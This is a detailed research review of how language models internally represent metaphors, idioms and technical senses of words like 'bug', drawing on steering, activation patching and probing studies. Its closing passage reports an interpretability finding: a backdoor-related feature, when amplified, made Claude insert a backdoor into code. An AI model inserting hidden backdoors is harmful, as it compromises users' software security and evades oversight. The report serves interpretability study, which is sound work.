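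The high score on VUA is a little puzzling because its literal and figurative examples didn't have to use the same nouns, as the GPT-5.1 pairs did. A noun such as *theory* is abstract even when someone uses it literally, so literal examples with such nouns should have scored as abstract and lowered the result. Perhaps most of the literal nouns in the sample were concrete. Otherwise, the direction must respond to something besides concreteness, and Ghosh and Jiang accept that it may include other properties that vary with concreteness.

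Predicted concreteness differed less between literal and figurative uses for verbs than for nouns. The models' predictions for *grasped* were fairly similar in "grasped the ball" and "grasped the opportunity". Much of the figurative language about software uses verbs, such as *hang*, *leak* and *crash*, so the results for nouns may not apply to it.

### Steering towards literal language

To test whether the direction affects what models write, Ghosh and Jiang asked them to rewrite sentences "clearly and naturally", with no mention of metaphor. While a model wrote, they steered it along the concreteness direction at one layer, with a strength of 40 for more literal text and −40 for more figurative text. Two people judged each result. The table shows how many of 100 sentences changed in the intended way:

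| Model | Literal to figurative, steered | Unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0 | 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 0 | 68 | 45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 0 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 0 | 75 | 39 |

Models already tend to remove figurative language when rewriting a sentence, and steering strengthened this tendency. Adding figurative language was much harder, and stronger steering often produced noise. Ghosh and Jiang report no comparison with random directions of the same length. Some of the 9 to 15 figurative sentences might therefore come from disturbing the model, since odd wording such as "the heavy door battled her attempts to push it open" can pass for a metaphor.

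In the published examples of literal steering, the model replaced metaphors with their meanings. An apology that "served as a bridge" became one that "provided a way" to heal a relationship, and a gatekeeper of family secrets became someone responsible for keeping them. The steered versions contain fewer physical objects than the originals. If the direction simply added physical content, steering towards its concrete end should have produced more of them.

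### What the shift rules out

Nouns shift towards the abstract end when used figuratively, which fits poorly with a strong form of source routing. If a model understood a window of opportunity by representing an actual window, *window* should score about as concrete in that phrase as in a sentence about broken glass. It scores as less concrete, so the model has at least adjusted its representation to the context.

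This shift is consistent with all the other answers. With separate senses, the model would retrieve an abstract meaning of *window*. With shared structure, it would use a general representation of something briefly open, which is more abstract than a window. The shift also fits the wording-only answer, because a model can recognise a metaphor in its input without using metaphors to represent the concept. It even fits a weaker form of source routing, in which the model doesn't represent the glass and the frame but still uses what it has learned about getting through an opening before it closes. The score measures only one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and knowledge about openings could be in other directions.

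The prompt also limits the conclusion, because a model that is about to rate concreteness will have information about concreteness in its activations. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models match people much better when a question names the property than when the models list properties freely, so naming concreteness in the prompt could have improved the match here too. For the six annotated collections, Ghosh and Jiang describe using the noun's activation. If they took it from the plain sentence, without the rating question, those results are better evidence about ordinary reading. The steering prompt didn't ask for a rating, but steering can't show that a model normally relies on the direction.

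Another difficulty is that Ghosh and Jiang left out the cases that most resemble programming vocabulary. They removed 14 sentences in which a noun had a second, established meaning, such as *root* in "square root". This was sensible in a study of figurative language, but *bug*, *thread* and *daemon* are much more like "square root" than like "window of opportunity".

### A map from literal to metaphorical meaning

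A direction for concreteness doesn't identify a metaphor's source domain. "A cold reception" and "a window of opportunity" can both be abstract, although the first metaphor comes from temperature and the second from buildings. Older research modelled the domains separately.

Gutiérrez, Shutova and colleagues (2016), in *Literal and Metaphorical Senses in Compositional Distributional Semantic Models*, used vectors calculated from how often words occur near each other. They represented a noun as a vector n and an adjective as a matrix A, which multiplies the noun's vector to give a vector for the whole phrase, p = An. They labelled 8,592 phrases, each containing one of 23 adjectives from eight source domains, including temperature ("warm coffee", "warm welcome"), taste and depth.

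They first compared one matrix per adjective with two, one for its literal uses and one for its metaphorical uses. Using two reduced the error in predicting phrase vectors by 4.4%, even though each matrix had fewer examples to learn from. They then tested the claim from conceptual metaphor theory that a whole domain shares one mapping. If C is the matrix for that mapping, then

A(metaphorical) n ≈ C A(literal) n

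For example, Gutiérrez and colleagues could learn the mapping C from *cold*, *heated* and *icy*, then use it to predict metaphorical phrases with *warm*. This reduced the error by 11.5% on average and helped with 18 of 19 adjectives. They concluded that these adjectives have separate but systematically related senses, not one abstract sense that covers both literal and metaphorical uses. They also pointed out that the mapping can be learned from ordinary text, without any bodily experience.

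The baselines were the literal matrix and no mapping. The researchers didn't try the temperature mapping on taste words, so part of the improvement may come from something common to all metaphorical phrases, such as their abstract nouns. The experiment also tested vectors that the researchers combined themselves, not the calculations of a model reading sentences.

### Distributed alignment search

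Ten years later, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, used the same phrases to look for a general representation of metaphor in seven language models. They turned the phrases into sentences such as "The welcome is warm" and showed each model four labelled examples before asking it to label a new sentence "literal" or "metaphoric". The models had roughly 7 to 72 billion weights and were right 80% to 91% of the time.

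The researchers began with activation patching. They ran a model on "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", copied activations from one run into the other, and recorded how much the label changed. As expected, the effect was large at the word that differed and at the end of the prompt. It was also large around the full stop after the sentence. The full stop is the same in both prompts, so any difference in its activations must come from the words before it.

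Copying a whole activation vector also copies information unrelated to metaphor. To find the relevant part, Li and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The method can find a property even when it is spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. The network mixes the inputs across two neurons through a 20-degree rotation. Copying one neuron's value from another run gives wrong answers, but if a researcher first rotates the activations back, each coordinate corresponds to one input and copying works perfectly.

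In a large model nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it. Li and colleagues looked for a *subspace*, a small set of directions, with this formula:

h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀm

Here h is the activation vector at the full stop, and m is the activation vector from a sentence of the other kind, or an average of many such vectors. The k columns of the matrix R are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, so RRᵀh is the part of h that lies in it. The formula replaces this part with the corresponding part of m and leaves the rest of h unchanged. With only one direction, the first two terms are the same as ablation. Training adjusts R for 1,000 steps, with the model's weights fixed, to make the replacement change the model's label as often as possible.

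*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new examples in which the replacement changes the output as the researchers predicted. It ranged from 0.64 in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 72B for a subspace of 16 or 32 directions trained on all eight domains. So replacing a small part of the activation vector is often enough to change the label. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the 8-billion-weight Llama reached 0.79, higher than the 70B model.

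A high score doesn't prove that the subspace represents what the researchers say it does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of method "what-then-where", since researchers decide what to look for and then search for a place that fits. Geiger and colleagues, for example, found what seemed to be a perfect representation of whether one word implies another, as *dog* implies *mammal*. It turned out to be two separate representations of which words were present.

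Similarly, Li and colleagues' metaphor subspace might partly represent whether the noun is abstract, the same kind of property that Ghosh and Jiang studied. Wit and welcomes are abstract, while skin and coffee are physical, so the noun alone is often enough to predict whether a phrase is metaphorical. Gutiérrez and colleagues classified 71% of their phrases correctly with a baseline that used only the noun's vector.

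Both studies used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so it would be easy to check how much the concreteness direction overlaps with the metaphor subspace. If u is a unit vector in the concreteness direction, the share of it that lies in the metaphor subspace is the squared length of Rᵀu. For a random direction and a 16-dimensional subspace, the expected share is 16/4,096, or about 0.4%. A much larger share would suggest that the two studies had partly found the same thing.

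### One metaphor subspace or several

Li and colleagues also trained a separate subspace for each source domain and compared it with the general one on that domain. The domain-specific subspace did worse for all eight domains in all seven models, often by a large margin. In Llama 3.1 8B, the general subspace scored 0.91 on depth, 0.84 on taste and 0.57 on temperature, while the domain-specific ones scored 0.34, 0.65 and 0.47.

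The general subspace had more training data, so the researchers retrained it on a reduced set for one model, Gemma 2 9B. They matched the number of examples to the smallest domain, which had 255:

| Domain | Own subspace | General subspace | General, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Light | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Strength | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
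| Substance | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Taste | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Temperature | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Texture | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

With less data, the general subspace was still better or about equal in six domains, but it was worse for light and temperature. The description of the control is also ambiguous, since it could mean 255 examples in total or 255 from each domain. If it means 255 from each, the general subspace would still have had about eight times as much data as the smallest domain.

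Li and colleagues take the comparison as evidence for a general concept of metaphor. But the general subspace works very well for depth, so the search that used only depth examples could have found it, but found nothing nearly as good. That search's low score probably has more to do with too little data or poor training than with how the model represents depth.

The general subspace was also trained on examples from every domain. Its sixteen directions are enough for two per domain, so it could be a set of specialised directions instead of one representation that all the domains share. Training the subspace without temperature examples and then applying it to temperature could test this. If it still changed labels for *cold* and *warm*, the case for a general representation would be much stronger.

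Another of their experiments comes closer to such a test. They calculated a difference-of-means vector from metaphors such as "The book is a puzzle" and applied it to adjectives, and then did the reverse. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete change in the model's prediction, the effect on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.14 to 0.67. The effect on some other models was very small. Because both sets of sentences appeared in prompts that asked for the same two labels, the vector may partly represent the answer the model is about to give.

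Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, reached the opposite conclusion after studying four adjectives in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. Tuomi subtracted the activations for a metaphorical use from those for a literal one, then converted the difference into words the same way the model converts its final activations into tokens. For *cold*, the literal side of the difference gave "Celsius" and the metaphorical side gave "tense" and "mood". For *bright*, the metaphorical side gave "gifted" and "grades".

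Tuomi then added one adjective's literal direction to a sentence about another. When the direction from *cold* was added to a sentence about a sharp review, the model continued "The tone was" with "below zero". A general direction for literal meaning should have made the review literally sharp instead. The directions for *cold* and *heavy*, adjectives that both describe moods, were fairly similar (cosine 0.58), but the direction for *bright* had little similarity to the others (0.03 to 0.14).

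This result is less surprising because the prompts also differed in topic. One was about ice and ended with "The temperature was", and the other was about a party and ended with "The atmosphere was". A direction computed from such a pair will reflect vocabulary about temperature and parties whether or not the model also has a general marker for metaphor. Averaging over many adjectives, as Li and colleagues did, would remove most of this topic vocabulary. A model could have both a general marker and separate links for each domain, and each study's method would be suited to finding one of them.

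### Effects on free text

Labelling a sentence is an artificial task, so Li and colleagues also asked models to explain what an adjective meant, without using the words "literal" or "metaphoric" in the prompt. Replacing the subspace's content once, as in the formula above, changed none of Gemma 2 9B's literal explanations into metaphorical ones, and only 2% of Qwen 2.5 72B's. The effect became clear only when the researchers multiplied the change by five.

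At that strength, steering with the subspace turned 12% to 47% of literal explanations metaphorical, depending on the model, and 9% to 19% of metaphorical ones literal. Steering towards metaphor with the simpler difference of means worked better in most models, changing 26% to 52% of literal explanations. Another model judged the explanations, and one of the researchers checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 79.

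These weak effects suggest that the subspace has more to do with labelling metaphors than with understanding them. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have another representation of metaphor elsewhere, suited to writing. Multiplying the change by five also pushes the activations well outside their normal range.

The steered explanations do show what kind of change steering makes. Asked about an icy pavement, the steered Llama 3.1 8B called it "extremely cold and unfriendly". It also described clear broth as "transparent and easy to understand". A general metaphor direction could not supply "unfriendly" for *icy* or "easy to understand" for *clear*. The model must have got these meanings from the adjectives, and steering made it more likely to use them. This would fit a model that stores separate senses of each word, with the direction affecting the choice between them, though the other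 answers could explain it too.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, give a better idea of how such directions affect ordinary writing, because they compared their directions with random ones. They subtracted the average activation for plain image captions from the average for metaphorical sentences, then used the difference to steer models as they continued other captions. With Qwen3-8B, steering raised the share of English continuations containing a metaphor from 35.2% to 64.8%. Random directions of the same length usually had little effect when averaged over several kinds of figurative language, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the increase.

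Directions from one language often worked in another. For example, a German metaphor direction led a model to call a kitchen "the heart of the home" in English. Liu and colleagues also averaged the directions from other languages, and this average often worked at least as well as the target language's own direction. They conclude that languages partly share a direction for figurative language. The shared direction probably doesn't contain particular source domains, since these vary between languages and the model still produced suitable English expressions.

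The shared part may be a general expressive style, since image captions are plain and metaphorical sentences often come from livelier kinds of text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their directions can reflect genre and register. When they replaced the captions with literal examples from the figurative collections, steering still had a positive effect on average, but its size varied. Directions for other figures of speech, such as irony, also increased the figure they were meant to produce. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models also looked like a matter of style. A direction like this could control how often a model writes *gremlin* without being part of how the model represents the fault.

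### Looking for the source domain

Neither a concreteness score nor a metaphor label shows whether a cold reception still has anything to do with temperature inside the model. Tuomi offers a hypothesis that would make this testable:

h(metaphorical) ≈ h(literal) + v

The vector v is a shift from the source domain towards the target domain. Any two activation vectors differ by some v, so the formula is informative only if v stays nearly the same from sentence to sentence. It was fairly stable for each of the four adjectives, with cosines of 0.64 to 0.88. If the hypothesis is right, the metaphorical representation starts from the literal one and keeps whatever v doesn't cancel. But v seems to cancel at least some temperature content, since temperature words appeared on its literal side.

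There is slight evidence that abstract uses of a word keep some of its literal content. *MoVE* (2026) describes a model that can mix a set of stored vectors differently for each token. For *bank*, the mixture depended clearly on whether the word meant a financial institution or the side of a river. For *cold*, the mixtures for literal and abstract uses differed only slightly more than those for two sentences with the same meaning. *MoVE* interprets this as support for conceptual metaphor theory, with the abstract use extending the literal one. The similarity may just come from both uses sharing a token, although the two senses of *bank* also share a token and had clearly different mixtures. Using the same stored vectors also doesn't show that the model infers anything about a cold reception from its knowledge of temperature.

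A more direct test would measure many literal properties at once. *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020) discusses 65 properties that researchers have used to describe 535 words, each thought to have some basis in the brain. It proposes predicting these properties from a model's representation of a word in context. A researcher could train the predictors on literal sentences and apply them to figurative ones. If "cold" in "a cold reception" scored high for unpleasantness but not for temperature, the representation would retain very little of the metaphor's source domain.

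For *gremlin*, the predictors would need to cover living things, movement and deliberate action. The researcher could compare a gremlin in a film with one in a payment system, and both with the plain description of the weekly failure. That description contains no metaphor, so it should score as literal on a metaphor direction even if the model represents the fault through creatures.

Concreteness could distort this test. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a direction from concrete to abstract among directions for steering a model towards various concepts. Animals such as eagles, ravens and beetles were at the concrete end, and probability and causality were at the abstract end. A probe for creatures might therefore partly measure concreteness, and its score for *gremlin* could fall when the word describes a fault in the payment system simply because a fault is more abstract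 than an animal. Comparing *gremlin* with an equally concrete word that isn't a creature, such as *roadblock*, would help to separate concreteness from being a creature. If the score for deliberate action stayed high for the gremlin and for the plain description while concreteness fell, the model might be keeping part of the creature's meaning. Ablation could then show whether the model's diagnosis depended on that part.

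## How a figurative reading forms across layers

Suppose a model reads "There is a gremlin in the payment system." With source routing, it would use the meaning of "gremlin" as a creature to work out what is wrong with the payments. With separate senses, it could interpret "gremlin" as a fault without using the creature meaning. Psychologists have similarly asked whether people who hear "kick the bucket" first think of a foot and a pail or immediately understand that it means dying.

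Researchers can look for literal and figurative meanings at each layer of a model. The order in which they appear isn't enough to show how the figurative reading forms, because a token starts with the same vector whatever it means in the sentence, so some literal information is usually there from the beginning. It is more useful to test whether the figurative reading depends on that information.

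Each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings information from earlier tokens to later ones and consists of several *heads* working in parallel. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Researchers number both layers and heads from 0.

### Two readings of an idiom

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies 245 idioms, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. The researchers put each idiom in an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model continues with *old* or *sick*, that suggests a figurative reading, in which the man would die, while *angry* suggests a literal one. A larger model supplied twenty likely words for each reading, and the researchers added up the probabilities that Llama gave to each set, calling the total F for the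 figurative words and L for the literal ones.

They then knocked out one part of one layer at a time, replacing its activations at the idiom's tokens with their average over all the idiom sentences. Knocking out attention in layer 1 lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16. Knocking out the early MLPs had a similar effect, but knocking out MLPs from layer 4 onwards made little difference. Layer 0 also mattered for plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so", so its role is more general. Layer 1 mattered much more for the idioms than for the paraphrases.

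Oh and colleagues tested whether these early components are enough to produce the figurative reading. They selected the twenty heads whose removal most reliably lowered F and raised L, then copied the activations of these heads and the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into its literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, F rose by 0.17 and L fell by 0.29. Copying activations from random components changed each by less than 0.01.

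The effect varied greatly between idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49 in the change in F. The average rise was 0.17, so if F had never fallen, the standard deviation could have been at most √(0.17 × 0.83), or about 0.38. The patch must therefore have made the figurative reading less likely for some idioms. The comparison with random components is also weaker than it looks, because 18 of the 20 selected heads are in the first four layers, but only 4 of the 20 random ones are, and later heads have little effect at the idiom's tokens. Random heads from the same early layers would have been a fairer comparison.

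The literal reading survives all this. Information from the idiom can reach the end of the sentence directly or by way of the next word, *because*. Oh and colleagues tested each route by inserting activations from one of the paraphrases. The table gives the largest change they found in any layer:

| Route | Inserted meaning | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *because* | Figurative | +0.17 | −0.09 |
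| Through *because* | Literal | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal | −0.10 | +0.10 |

They conclude that the route through *because* favours the figurative reading and the direct route favours the literal one. The evidence for the claim about the direct route is stronger. Replacing the literal meaning on that route lowered L by 0.25, much more than replacing it on the route through *because*. But replacing the figurative meaning lowered F by the same amount on both routes, so the figurative reading doesn't seem to rely especially on *because*.

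A context that favours the literal reading weakens the figurative one but doesn't stop it from forming. When the preceding sentence was about a vending machine that had kept the man's coins, knocking out the MLP in layer 1 still lowered F by up to 0.33, so the model was retrieving the idiom's figurative meaning even where it didn't fit. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the reading back towards a literal kick.

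The model retrieves an idiom's figurative meaning within a few layers, keeps the literal one available, and uses the context to choose between them. This is nearly the opposite of working out the literal meaning first and deriving the figurative one from it. But "kick the bucket" is a hard case for source routing, since few people can say what buckets have to do with death. Oh and colleagues also chose idioms that people had judged plausible when taken literally, which makes the literal reading more likely to survive. It might not survive for an idiom such as "by and large".

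### How a model recognises an idiom

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, used a different method on eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B and also found that their meanings form early. One test compared the activations at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with those at the end of "That was easy". Their cosine similarity was about 0.6 by layer 4, but it stayed below about 0.45 for altered phrases such as "That was a slice of cake".

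Gomes then replaced the connections between words, one at a time, with those from the altered phrases, and recorded which replacements changed the similarity. Nearly all the important connections were in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Most of the processing happened at the idiom's last word, which makes sense because "a piece of" could also continue with *advice*.

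Head 0 in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms. It could be responding to a general sign that a phrase is an idiom, or to each idiom separately. A head gives every token a *query* vector and a *key* vector, and a token attends to an earlier one when the dot product of its query with the earlier token's key is large. If there were a general idiom direction, *bucket* should match *missed* almost as well as it matches *kicked*. Gomes tested four idioms of the same form:

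| Query from | Key from *kicked* | Key from *hit* | Key from *missed* | Key from *faced* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bucket* | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| *sack* | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| *boat* | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| *music* | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

Each word matches its own partner best, so the head uses a different direction for each idiom. The model appears to store idioms individually, as it would separate senses of a word, and to retrieve them using some of the same components. It could still detect figurative language in general at a later stage. For example, Li and colleagues found a metaphor subspace at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B.

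Literal meaning helps the head recognise a phrase. When Gomes replaced *bucket* with *buckets* or *pail*, the match with *kicked* fell only from 72 to an average of 66. Removing all of a model's information about buckets might therefore stop it from interpreting "kick the bucket" correctly. This would look like evidence for source routing, even though the model had only lost its means of finding the stored meaning. Ablating creature content could produce the same false positive for *gremlin*. Testing with a plain description of the fault would avoid this problem because it contains no idiom or metaphor to recognise.

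Gomes studied only eight idioms in one model and chose the thresholds for important connections partly by judgement. Gomes also suggests that the model keeps both the literal and figurative readings until the context makes clear which is meant. Gomes didn't test this directly, but the direct route that Oh and colleagues found supports it.

### Technical senses of ordinary words

*Bug* and *leak* are single words, so a model doesn't have to combine several tokens to recognise them. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It compares unrelated meanings, such as a river *bank* and a financial one, with related meanings. Some of the related meanings are computing terms borrowed from everyday words, such as a *mouse* in the kitchen and a wireless mouse, or a dark *cloud*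 and a data cloud.

In all three models, the representations of a word's two uses were farthest apart in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between them rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. A researcher who compared representations of *bug* only in the late layers could therefore underestimate how well a model separates the insect from the fault. The models' next-word predictions for the two uses, however, differed most in the late layers.

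Scott and colleagues also copied a word's activations from one sentence into the other. In the middle layers, this replaced 56% to 79% of the ten most likely next words with those of the other sentence. In the late layers, it replaced well over 90%, but that is almost guaranteed because the model computes the next word from the copied vector. In some of their sentence pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the clue comes after the ambiguous word, so a left-to-right model can't use it when processing that word.

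The distance between a word's two uses was almost the same whether their meanings were related or unrelated. This favours separate senses, since if the representation of a computer mouse drew heavily on the rodent, the two should have stayed closer together than the two meanings of "bank" did. But the study measured only distance, and didn't test whether the representation of a data cloud still contained anything about weather.

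*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) suggests a way to test whether a model has separate senses for a word or one shared meaning. It reports that models choose between two unrelated senses of an invented word mainly in the middle layers, but can leave a word with one broad meaning unspecified. If *bug* has separate senses, the model should settle on the insect or the fault mainly in those layers. If the model represents both as some small, unwelcome thing, it might leave unspecified which one is meant.

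Sparse autoencoders could give a misleading answer. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 18% to 32% of the features examined in GPT-2 were active for different senses of the same word. One feature responded similarly to 232 ambiguous words, including *foot*, *church* and *dance*, which have no obvious concept in common. So a feature that is active for both the insect and software senses of *bug* may be responding to the spelling. To count as shared structure, it should also respond to *beetle* or to a plain description of a fault.

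### A word's path as a signal

Idioms and ambiguous words are mostly familiar, but *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues, 2026) included more vivid metaphors. It compared the same word in literal and figurative sentences, such as *crushed* in "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". Its measure, *conditional scale entropy*, treats the word's path through the layers as a signal, like a sound recording.

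The first step reduces the word's activation vector at each layer to one number, its position along a direction that separates metaphorical from literal uses. A 24-layer model gives 25 numbers, one for the starting vector and one for each layer. The second step uses a *wavelet transform* to compare this sequence with waves of different widths. A narrow wave detects a change within about one layer, and a wide wave detects a gradual change over many. The transform gives a strength z for every width at each point in the sequence.

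The third step converts these strengths into shares that add up to 1, and the last step calculates how evenly they are spread:

pⱼ = zⱼ² / (z₁² + z₂² + …)

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If one width has the entire share, the entropy H is zero. With two widths, H is 0.69 if their shares are equal and 0.33 if they are 90% and 10%. Doubling every change in the signal doesn't change the shares, so H depends on the pattern of the changes and not their overall size.

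Chakrabarti and colleagues tested 25 sentence pairs in five models with 124 million to 20 billion weights. In every model, metaphors had higher entropy over a continuous stretch of layers within the first two-thirds of the model. The difference was small. In GPT-2 Medium, it averaged 0.017 over those layers, where the entropy was between 2.2 and 3.1.

Metaphorical sentences might be harder to process than literal ones, so a control experiment compared ten pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity. In one pair, a knife cuts bread and a surgeon cuts through several layers of tissue. The average difference was −0.0005, and no layer showed a significant effect. This kind of difficulty therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, though ten pairs could miss a small effect.

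Another control kept the meaning roughly constant. It used ten sets of three sentences, such as "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". Both metaphors had higher entropy than the literal sentence and differed little from each other. Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from figurative expression rather than the sentence's meaning. But the metaphors end in nouns and the literal sentence ends in an adjective, which could also affect the signal. Adding a literal sentence that ends in a noun, such as "She is a sprinter", would have helped test this.

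Higher entropy has been interpreted as broader coordination between layers. However, a single abrupt change can also match waves of several widths, and the entropy at a given layer depends on that layer's distance from the change. Some of the difference in entropy could therefore come from the model processing metaphors slightly earlier or later. The location of the effect also depends on the chosen direction. In 200 pairs of naturally occurring sentences, the effect appeared at positions 0 to 4 with the original direction, but at positions 5 to 10 with a very similar direction (cosine 0.96) calculated from those sentences.

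The most informative result about source domains is that the measure barely distinguishes the lightning bolt metaphor, which comes from weather, from the bullet metaphor, which comes from weapons. It detects that the model processes figurative words differently from literal ones, but not whether the model uses information about storms or guns. Nobody has yet disrupted the pattern to test whether this impairs the model's understanding.

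### When the literal meaning gets through

A model that relied too much on a metaphor's source should sometimes mistakenly include that source in its explanation. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling LLMs' Metaphorical Understanding*, looked for such mistakes in seven models. They illustrate the mistake by interpreting "fall in love" as dropping down from love, but they don't report a model giving that answer.

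Their method starts with pairs of metaphors such as "The computer is a race car" and "The computer is a tortoise". A separate model converts human explanations of the two metaphors ("runs fast" and "runs slow") and a third literal sentence about speed into *embeddings*, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The three embeddings define a plane. The farther a model's own explanation is from this plane, the more irrelevant content it should contain. The average distance ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

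Ye and colleagues report that 15% to 25% of the output was conceptually irrelevant. This figure appears to come from the distances and angles, not from a count of wrong explanations. The measure can also miss obvious mistakes. A model that said the tortoise "runs fast" would score very well, because "runs fast" and "runs slow" are both on the plane.

Large distances often indicate a misreading. When an annotator checked 25 of o3-mini's explanations with small distances, 24 were correct. Of 25 with large distances, 11 were wrong, 7 were partly right and 7 were correct. In one published example, a model took "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" to mean they had the privilege of legal representation, when the intended joke was that the monks weren't very honourable.

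The explanation clearly includes ideas about lawyers. The model may have used information about lawyers to interpret the metaphor and kept too much of it. Or it may have failed to find a figurative meaning and used the literal one instead, as Llama did when Oh and colleagues disabled its early layers. Embeddings of the finished text can't distinguish these two cases because they contain no record of what happened inside the model.

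Ye and colleagues also asked models for twenty literal substitutes for a metaphorical word, with and without its sentence, and did the same for metaphorical substitutes for a literal word. Overlap scores between the answers with and without the sentence were roughly 65% to 80%, which they take as a sign that models rely more on fixed associations between words than on context. The scoring was generous, since one shared word was enough for a full score. When DeepSeek-R1 gave literal substitutes for metaphorical words, the overlap was 81% overall and 75% for unusual metaphors, so context may matter a little more for unusual metaphors.

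### Conventional bugs and fresher goblins

According to the career of metaphor theory, people work out a new metaphor by comparison but can retrieve the meaning of a familiar one. *Bug* and *leak* are as conventional as most idioms, so a model may retrieve their technical senses in its early and middle layers without using much of what it knows about insects or water. *Goblin*, used for a software fault, is newer, and a model may have to work out what the writer means from what it knows about goblins. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested technical metaphors of different ages.

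Two findings make it plausible that novel metaphors need more processing than conventional ones. The entropy effect that Chakrabarti and colleagues measured was about half as large for the mostly conventional metaphors in natural text as for the vivid ones they had written (0.17 against 0.34 standard deviations). But the natural sentences were less carefully matched, which could also have weakened the effect. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, found that models tend to give lower probabilities to words that people judge to be novel metaphors, such as *arrested* in "The arrested water shone". In natural text, the correlation between novelty and *surprisal* (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) was between 0.31 and 0.42, and it was weaker in larger models. Unexpected words may need more processing even when they are literal, so a fair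 comparison between *bug* and *goblin* would have to match how predictable they are.

How novel a metaphor is also depends on the model. OpenAI's reward made its models write *goblin* more often, so a goblin in the payment system may be less unusual for GPT-5.5 than for a model without that training. OpenAI could compare its models from before and after the reward to see whether the later ones represent the same metaphor as more conventional.

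*Heisenbug* has an established meaning, but a model probably has to combine the word's tokens to reach it, as it does with the words of an idiom. Early attention should therefore matter more for *heisenbug* than for *bug*, even though both are conventional.

A researcher could test these predictions by disabling one layer at a time while a model processes three reports that blame the same fault on a *bug*, a *heisenbug* or a *goblin*, then asking it for a diagnosis. If the early layers are enough for *bug* but *goblin* requires later ones, those later layers are the best place to look for creature content. The researcher could then remove that content and repeat the test, adding the plain description of the weekly failure. If the diagnosis gets worse only for *goblin*, the model uses creature content to interpret an unfamiliar word but doesn't need it to diagnose the fault.

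## Internal features shared by physical and abstract cases

Before removing creature content from a model, a researcher has to find it, and could start by looking for a unit that is active for both creatures and faults. Nobody appears to have reported such a unit, but researchers have found neurons and features that respond both to a physical object and to something more abstract. Those examples help show how much finding a unit for creatures and faults would prove about metaphor.

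### Piggy banks and hidden cameras

An early example comes from CLIP, a system that learned from images and their captions. In 2021, OpenAI found that some of CLIP's neurons responded to the same theme in different forms, and wrote that these neurons "generalize across the literal and the iconic". One neuron responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$".

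These examples have less to do with metaphor than they seem to. A piggy bank symbolizes saving, but people don't understand finance by mapping it onto piggy banks. CLIP may have connected spiders with Spider-Man because captions use the same word for both, and a word with two separate senses would be enough to explain that connection.

Sharing a neuron can also cause mistakes. When the researchers forced the finance neuron to be active, CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank. A model that used one representation of evasion for foxes and faults would need other information to tell them apart. Without it, the model might apply advice about foxes, such as leaving out bait, to a crashing server.

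In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a more relevant case in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature was active in discussions of *backdoors*, hidden ways into a program that avoid its normal security checks. It was also active for images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside, and advertisements for keyloggers, which record what someone types. The autoencoder was trained only on text, so the connection with the images must already have been in Claude's activations.

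When the researchers fixed the feature at a high value, Claude added a backdoor to its code, with a variable called "socket_backdoor". So the feature can affect what Claude writes as well as respond to what Claude reads.

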